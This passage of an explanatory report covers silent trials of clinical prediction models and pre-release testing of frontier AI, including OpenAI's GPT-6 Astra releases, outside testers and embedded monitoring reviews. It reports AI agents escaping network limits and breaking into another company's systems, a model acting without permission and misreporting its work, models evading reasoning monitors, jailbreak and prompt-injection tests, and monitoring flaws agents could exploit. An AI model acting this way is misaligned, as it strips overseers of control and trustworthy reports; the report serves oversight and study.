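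The paper also breaks down the results by sex, side of the swelling, ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was above 90% in every group where it could be measured. The paper reports that specificity was above 50% in all cases, but its figures give 48% for swelling on the left side. Some of the reassuring results rest on very little data, such as the 100% sensitivity for girls, which comes from six observations of obstructed kidneys. A trial of this size can miss poor performance in a small group.

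### Current practice in hospitals

Recent trials use the method for different kinds of prediction, including how long children with heart conditions would stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes six months of a model's hidden predictions for 1,052 admissions in early 2024. The researchers grouped the results by month, which can reveal a gradual decline in performance that a single average would hide.

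Another group ran software in Britain's National Health Service that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest X-rays, and hid its results from radiologists. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the group used these results to help choose the software's settings and prepare a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the software would be acceptably safe to use. Because radiologists could not see the results, hospital managers could approve the trial as an evaluation of an existing service.

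*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found that many experts recommend a silent trial, in which a model is tested before anyone acts on its output. There is no standard way to run one, so two hospitals can both report a successful silent trial after testing quite different things. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review of silent trials led by the university's researchers. Some trials measured things that had no clinical use, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, one of the reviewers, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

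McCradden also leads an international project to write such guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for the value of testing AI where staff will use it. The Toronto trial supports their argument, because a change of file format within one hospital made a good model useless.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

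The Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63 in Michigan. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, which combined later studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found 0.65. In Michigan the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while issuing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Among 1,000 patients, about 180 would trigger alerts, and only about 23 of those would have sepsis. The researchers found this using only the model's scores and the patients' later records, so a hospital could have done the same in a silent run before turning on the alerts.

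In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. By August 2025, organisations representing 731 hospitals were using the new version, although more than 100 organisations still used the original.

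The new version's scores triggered the alerts, while the old version ran silently in the background. Wong and colleagues write that testing both silently would have been ideal but was not feasible, because the hospitals depended on the alerts to care for patients. Using live alerts may have made the new model look better than it was, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis partly on the basis of doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert could prompt those orders. The effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

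The 2026 results also show why a hospital should not copy another hospital's settings. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one hospital system had to set the alarm at 14 and another at 37. If the first had used 37, it would have missed many more cases. Even with the alarm set for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

### Counting false alarms

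When a condition is rare, most of the alarms from a fairly accurate model can still be false. Suppose a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition. It flags 160 of the 200 patients who have the condition and misses 40. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,800 who don't, or 980 patients. The staff get 1,140 alarms, and only 14% of them are correct.

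Of the 1,140 alarms, 980 are false, which gives a false alarm ratio of 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the tornado warnings of 3 May 1999. If the hospital treats these 10,000 patients over 30 days, its staff will get 38 alarms a day, about 33 of them false.

The same model would look better in a hospital where 4% of patients had the condition. It would give 320 true alarms and 960 false ones, so 25% of its alarms would be correct. A hospital can also set a stricter cut-off. If this raised specificity to 95% but lowered sensitivity to 65%, the original 10,000 patients would produce 130 true alarms and 490 false ones. Staff would have about half as many alarms to check, but the model would miss 30 more patients with the condition.

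A silent run lets a hospital count all of these before any alarm sounds, as well as how often the alarm would repeat for the same patient. The Epic model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the total but not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

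### Whether staff will act on the alarms

A silent run cannot show how staff will respond to alarms. If they responded to nine in ten of the 160 true alarms in the example, 144 patients would get attention. If weeks of false alarms led staff to ignore half of the true ones, only 80 patients would, although the model's sensitivity would still be 80%. Some of the patients who got attention would gain nothing from the alarm because their doctors had already recognised the problem.

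A visible alarm, unlike a hidden one, can also do harm. A doctor may order an unnecessary test because of a false alarm, or feel reassured when the model raises no alarm about a sick patient. *High Time for Pathology AI* argues that a silent run of software that examines tissue samples can measure its accuracy, speed and technical reliability, but cannot directly show that it reduces anyone's workload.

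To find out whether an alarm helps, a hospital has to let some staff see its output and compare what happens with and without it. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* describes this as a separate kind of study that measures whether doctors act differently or sooner and whether patients do better. The weather testbed could study such reactions without risk to the public, but a hospital testing an alarm on its own wards has to let it affect real patients.

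## What happens to a frontier AI model between training and release?

A large AI developer starts testing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, before training is finished. It then picks a version to release, measures how much harm that version could do without its safeguards, tests the safeguards, and decides whether to go ahead. The developer is often testing a model that will change within a week, whereas a hospital running a silent trial can leave its model unchanged for months while the results come in. The people who judge the developer's results also work for the company that hopes to sell the model.

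OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a good deal about this process in 2026, after agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into three stages. In research, the company trains and tests models in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use them for practical work. In external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review before each new stage.

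### Tests on unfinished versions

During training, a developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints, and can test any of them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to choose a checkpoint and test that too if it forecasts that a model could pose a risk of severe harm before release. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

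Staff can stop a training run when monitoring software detects a problem. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the software should raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't then show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

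On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. Software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, but the control can't shorten the time people take to decide to give that order.

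GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, had to pass tests of its alignment (how far it acts as its developer and users intend) before employees could use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, adds that Astra's use was then restricted for a period before more employees got it as a coding agent.

Few developers say how long the internal stage lasts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) works out one case from published dates. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April.

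### Measuring what the candidate can do

Once OpenAI has a candidate for release, its testers try to find out how much a determined criminal could get from it. They use the strongest settings, the best available tools and, where necessary, a version with reduced safeguards, which almost never refuses requests. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers may also train the model further, as a criminal could.

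Some of the tests are automated, with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Slower studies, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", check whether the automated results are correct. They can involve outside specialists or experiments in a biology laboratory. Anthropic used a version of Mythos Preview without safeguards in a trial on a virology protocol. Delaney and colleagues note that the trial compared people using this version with people using an older Claude model and people with no AI help.

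Testing of Astra's cyber abilities began with automated scoring and moved on to study by experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

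Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It built an attack that began when the browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's sandbox, and ran commands on the underlying computer. This result is hard to explain as memorization.

The testers put their results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The committee can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a more detailed investigation. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

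### Testing the safeguards

A second document, the Safeguards Report, covers the risk that a user gets harmful help from the model and the risk that the model does harm without anyone asking for it.

To test for the first danger, OpenAI tried jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them in one set of cyber tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such percentages can be misleading because an attacker can keep trying. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

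OpenAI used automated attackers that changed their approach after each reply, and counted the model as passing only if every attack attempt failed. An outside firm, Gray Swan, tested whether instructions hidden in files or web pages could take control of the model. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

For the second danger, researchers gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a second secret string in the test equipment, where a model could steal it instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the equipment about half the time. (OpenAI's documents give figures from 48% to 56%, with the lowest in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.) Astra never attacked the equipment, even though it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of cases.

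This is encouraging but narrow evidence, since the test involved two planted services and one kind of task. Astra did worse than its predecessor in another respect, because it has more control over the reasoning it writes out before acting, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a backup in case the model's alignment failed.

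Outside testers contribute evidence at this stage. The contents list of OpenAI's card includes alignment tests by AISI and by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides when a model warrants outside testing, and the testers have no vote on release.

### Thresholds and the people who apply them

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability and sets two thresholds for each.

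| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives real help to someone with basic training in making a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with laboratory equipment, makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
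| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Under OpenAI's rules, a model at the High level needs security controls during development. If it reaches that level in biology or cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

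The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger protections or different terms of release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. Under these rules, therefore, only people at OpenAI or on its board can stop the process.

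The rules also let OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pausing training or delaying release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version centers on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports. It still has capability thresholds,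 including one for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which Delaney and colleagues cite.

A developer that pauses alone may lose the lead to a less careful one, which is a serious argument for Anthropic's change. But any company in a close race can make the same argument. A promise to pause only when comfortably ahead doesn't apply when competition is fiercest, which is also when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

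### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level in any category. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching its preliminary conclusion, and began releasing the model less than four weeks later.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls |
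| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Assigned Astra the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations and published the system card |
| 9 September | Revised the card to explain the limits of its alignment tests |

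OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pauses to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part, and to early evidence about Astra's abilities. Help Net Security reported on 19 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for upgrades to their computing environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first.

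Whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development depends on how one reads the rule. The company never stopped all work on Astra. It paused whatever failed the new controls and continued smaller-scale work under stricter ones. When it formally assigned the Critical level, it had already written new requirements, and it had restarted its largest run four days earlier. A sympathetic reader would say that OpenAI didn't need to halt because it had specified the safeguards, but a sceptic would answer that it wrote the standard in the same weeks that it wanted the model to pass.

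OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had become outdated. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a rewrite was under way, when Astra's release was weeks away.

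OpenAI restricted the model's strongest cyber functions at release. A small group of testers got access first, and the company planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Other users got a version trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, with software that monitored for misuse and for unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

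The alignment evidence for the release was mixed. In simulated office work without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, in simulated tests. Both results can be right because they concern different situations, but AISI's finding is a reason to doubt that Astra was better behaved in every situation.

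### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

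GPT-6.1 Astra also gave inaccurate accounts of its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done. Jain said OpenAI wants agents that push through obstacles, but an agent trained to persist may also treat a refused permission as an obstacle.

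OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra although it had crossed the company's highest capability threshold. Weeks later it held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour rather than any new dangerous ability, according to the published accounts. The thresholds measure what a model can do, and a model that crosses one can still be released if its safeguards are strong enough. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a separate standard for how a model acts when nobody is trying to misuse it. Jain called that standard a particularly high bar, but the reports give no figure for it, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short.

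OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training its most capable systems only recently, after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

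GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1, it is hard to know how far OpenAI fixed that model's faults and how far it decided to accept them.

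### Release in stages since GPT-2

OpenAI was already withholding models from the public in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company feared that people would use the full version to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in May and August, then the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

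The delay gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise the model's writing. It protected the public less than it might have, because two graduate students released their own copy of the full-sized model in August. OpenAI could stop before the next stage, but it could not withdraw a model once it had published the weights.

Developers now usually keep the weights private and gradually give more users access to more functions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access to Mythos Preview. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. The company was concerned that the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

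The case for gradual release starts with the limits of testing. If a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, some of its abilities will first appear in use, and it is better to discover them with a thousand users than with a hundred million. Gradual release can also give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool, and developers can improve their safeguards between stages. For example, OpenAI based Astra's external monitoring on the system it had used with its own employees.

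These benefits depend on who takes part and how long the stage lasts. Partners chosen because they are trustworthy will reveal little about misuse. Astra's limited release was short. On 3 September, OpenAI planned to offer the model "over the coming days" to all paying ChatGPT users except those on the cheapest plans. Two days earlier, the company was still reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its V8 test to V8's maintainers. Defenders therefore had to rely mainly on the restrictions on cyber functions for a head start.

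### Commercial pressure and time for testing

A longer test costs a developer sales and may let a rival launch first. Delaney and colleagues write that the period before release has shortened, from about six months for GPT-4 to three weeks for GPT-5. The three weeks is how long METR, a non-profit tester, had with GPT-5, and Delaney and colleagues point out that OpenAI may have tested it for longer. The two figures measure different things, so they suggest a trend but don't show its size.

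In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that it can now release better models more often and needs automated tests to keep up, with only occasional deeper studies. This need not make testing worse, since software can run thousands of trials in an afternoon, but it does leave less room for the expert work that found Astra's browser attack.

Releases came quickly in the autumn of 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, counts two launches in September, GPT-6 Astra followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing fits the suspicion that business interests determine release dates, but it doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test.

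Mistakes in the GPT-6 Astra system card are slightly better evidence of haste. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in the alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere, which would have been useful to readers on the day of release. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. However, a slower process can produce errors too, and OpenAI did publish its corrections.

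However, OpenAI also made several decisions that lost it time and money. It delayed parts of Astra's development, abandoned a launch planned for October, and stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after the incident of 20 September. These decisions are evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what OpenAI does. OpenAI made them while under unusual scrutiny because its agents had broken into another company's systems, so they are weaker evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

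## Who outside the developer tests unreleased models, and on what terms?

Two government institutes, one American and one British, test unreleased models, and so do a few non-profits and specialist firms. They nearly always work by agreement with the developer, which decides what they can see, how long they have and sometimes what they can publish. A tester that finds something alarming can warn the developer or the government, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

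### Government testing in the United States

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. It made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

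By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, NIST says, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials could use secret knowledge of weapons or government networks that they could not share with a company. But the public may never learn what such a test covered or found. NIST's announcement gives no results for the 40 evaluations either, so readers cannot tell from it how much danger CAISI has found.

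OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. A team with less time might have reported them as harmless. After more analysis, CAISI combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

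CAISI also builds its own tests. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had also helped the company Scale AI write 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test's developers kept its data secret. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

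In August 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it on 2 June, before AI agents broke into real companies' systems that summer. The government can only invite developers to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

### Britain's access and the dispute of autumn 2026

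The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. Britain has no major AI developers of its own, so the institute depends on foreign companies. In September 2026 it became clear that the institute also depends on the White House.

On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In its launch announcement, Anthropic promised to work with the US government on extending access to more partners at home and abroad,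 according to Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An unnamed American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said the government wanted to secure US systems first and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, which treated it as a change of policy in a report carried by Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. AISI's earlier access to Astra is consistent with both accounts, because US agencies may have tested that model first.

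The American request is defensible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software could be turned against government computers, and every extra organisation with access is another place from which someone could steal it. But testers rarely have time to work one after another. If a company releases a model a few weeks after finishing it, the institute that goes second may get it only after the public does. Two sets of testers can also find different things, as AISI and OpenAI did when they tested Astra's behaviour.

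On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington that Narayan had lobbied for. The Indian Express is more cautious, noting that he did not name all the models and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. When a reporter asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

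### Who can stop a release

NIST says the American agreements support "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no power to delay a model's release. AISI has no such power either. But a government can use other powers to restrict who gets a model, even if the developer volunteered it for testing. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

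The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model and its source code. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the company if it refuses. These powers cover models on the European market. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so it is better placed to remove a dangerous model than to prevent its release.

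Some rules require developers to bring in outsiders. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, cite two examples. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to having outsiders assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

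Auditing a company's compliance is different from testing its model. An auditor could confirm that the company had published and followed its safety rules without learning whether its newest model can write a computer virus. A yearly audit is also slow for an industry in which OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor within eleven weeks.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

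### What testers receive, and what they can miss

Outside testers' access can range from a week of sending questions to a model to months of studying its inner workings. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about it, and time. Its main concern is false negatives, in which testers fail to find a dangerous ability that the model has. The developer may then release the model, wrongly believing that it lacks the ability.

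| What testers may receive | How a false all-clear can arise without it |
|---|---|
| Queries before release | Testers have to wait for the public version, whose safeguards and usage limits hide what it can do |
| A reduced-safeguard version | The model refuses a dangerous request, and testers mistake this for inability |
| Reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) | Testers cannot tell a model that failed from one that held back |
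| Fine-tuning (extra training on the testers' own examples) | Abilities that a little more training would bring out stay hidden |
| Log-probabilities (how likely the model was to choose each word) | A rare but dangerous answer never appears in the sample |
| Weights and internal activity | The model behaves well until it meets a hidden trigger, or deliberately does badly, and its answers give no sign of this |
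| Documents on training, safeguards and internal tests | Testers do not know where to look, or repeat a mistake the developer has already made |
| Time | A test fails because of a fault in its design, and nobody can repair it and run it again |

Access to log-probabilities is a technical detail that can matter a lot, because testers can use them to estimate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for it to turn up. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in every 1,000 tries. Testers who ask the question 500 times have about a 61% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^500). If a million users then ask it, about 1,000 will get the dangerous answer.

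Charnock and colleagues group these kinds of access into three levels. At Access Level 1, testers can query the model, including earlier checkpoints and versions with reduced safeguards, and read its reasoning traces. They also get basic information such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. The paper suggests this level for minor updates and low-risk models. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and detailed accounts of how the developer ran its own tests, and suits a model with a large jump in ability. Access Level 3 also lets testers examine the model's internal activity, the contents of its training data and the developer's full test reports. It might suit an even larger jump, when the decision to release depends on the result.

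The paper matches the three levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice, but a company could reasonably read the Code differently, because it asks for "appropriate" access without defining the word. The Code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR's three weeks with GPT-5 came to only 15 working days. As of January 2026, no outside tester was known to have had Level 3 access to the internal workings of a model whose weights were private.

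A developer that limits testers in one way can sometimes compensate by giving them more of something else. Log-probabilities reduce the number of questions testers need to ask, so they help when time is short. Extra documents help less, because testers with only a week may not have time to read them. Some kinds of access have no substitute. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave when it sees a certain phrase is very hard to find by asking questions, even for someone who has read every document about the model.

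Developers have reasons to limit testers' access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. A tester who can fine-tune a model, or use one without refusals, has a tool that could help with a real attack. People who test for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, giving testers temporary accounts and using confidentiality agreements. They think frontier developers can already provide Level 2 access. Better access can also help the developer, because testers who can repeat and correct their work are less likely to report a danger that isn't there.

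Some developers have become more open with outside testers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning traces, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Testers inside the company

Even testers with full access to a model learn little about how its developer uses it. They could find that an agent can disable a security program, for instance, without knowing whether anyone at the company would notice. In an embedded evaluation, testers work inside the company, with access to its systems, documents and staff much like an employee's. They can read the company's rule for responding to an alert, set one off to see what happens, and ask the engineers about any delay in the response.

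METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one weakness in which changing a single setting made the software misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A remote tester with a copy of the monitoring software might have missed it, because the copy could have left out the faulty part.

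A second pilot ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two could study internal code and documents and question some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring or got around security limits. OpenAI said it had since patched all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the repairs.

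OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on 22 October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the testers were not free to disclose that the company had redacted something, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

Two researchers could examine only a small part of a company OpenAI's size in three weeks. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI that summer. They planned two days on site but needed six, and they still could not query the model involved. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

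Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that embedded evaluators stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, and the company would have to explain any refusal. If the company did not deal with a serious problem, the evaluators could take it to the board and eventually to a government body. Occasional visits are easier to arrange, but a company that chooses the dates can invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A permanent team could also check that fixes work, which the researchers at OpenAI had not done.

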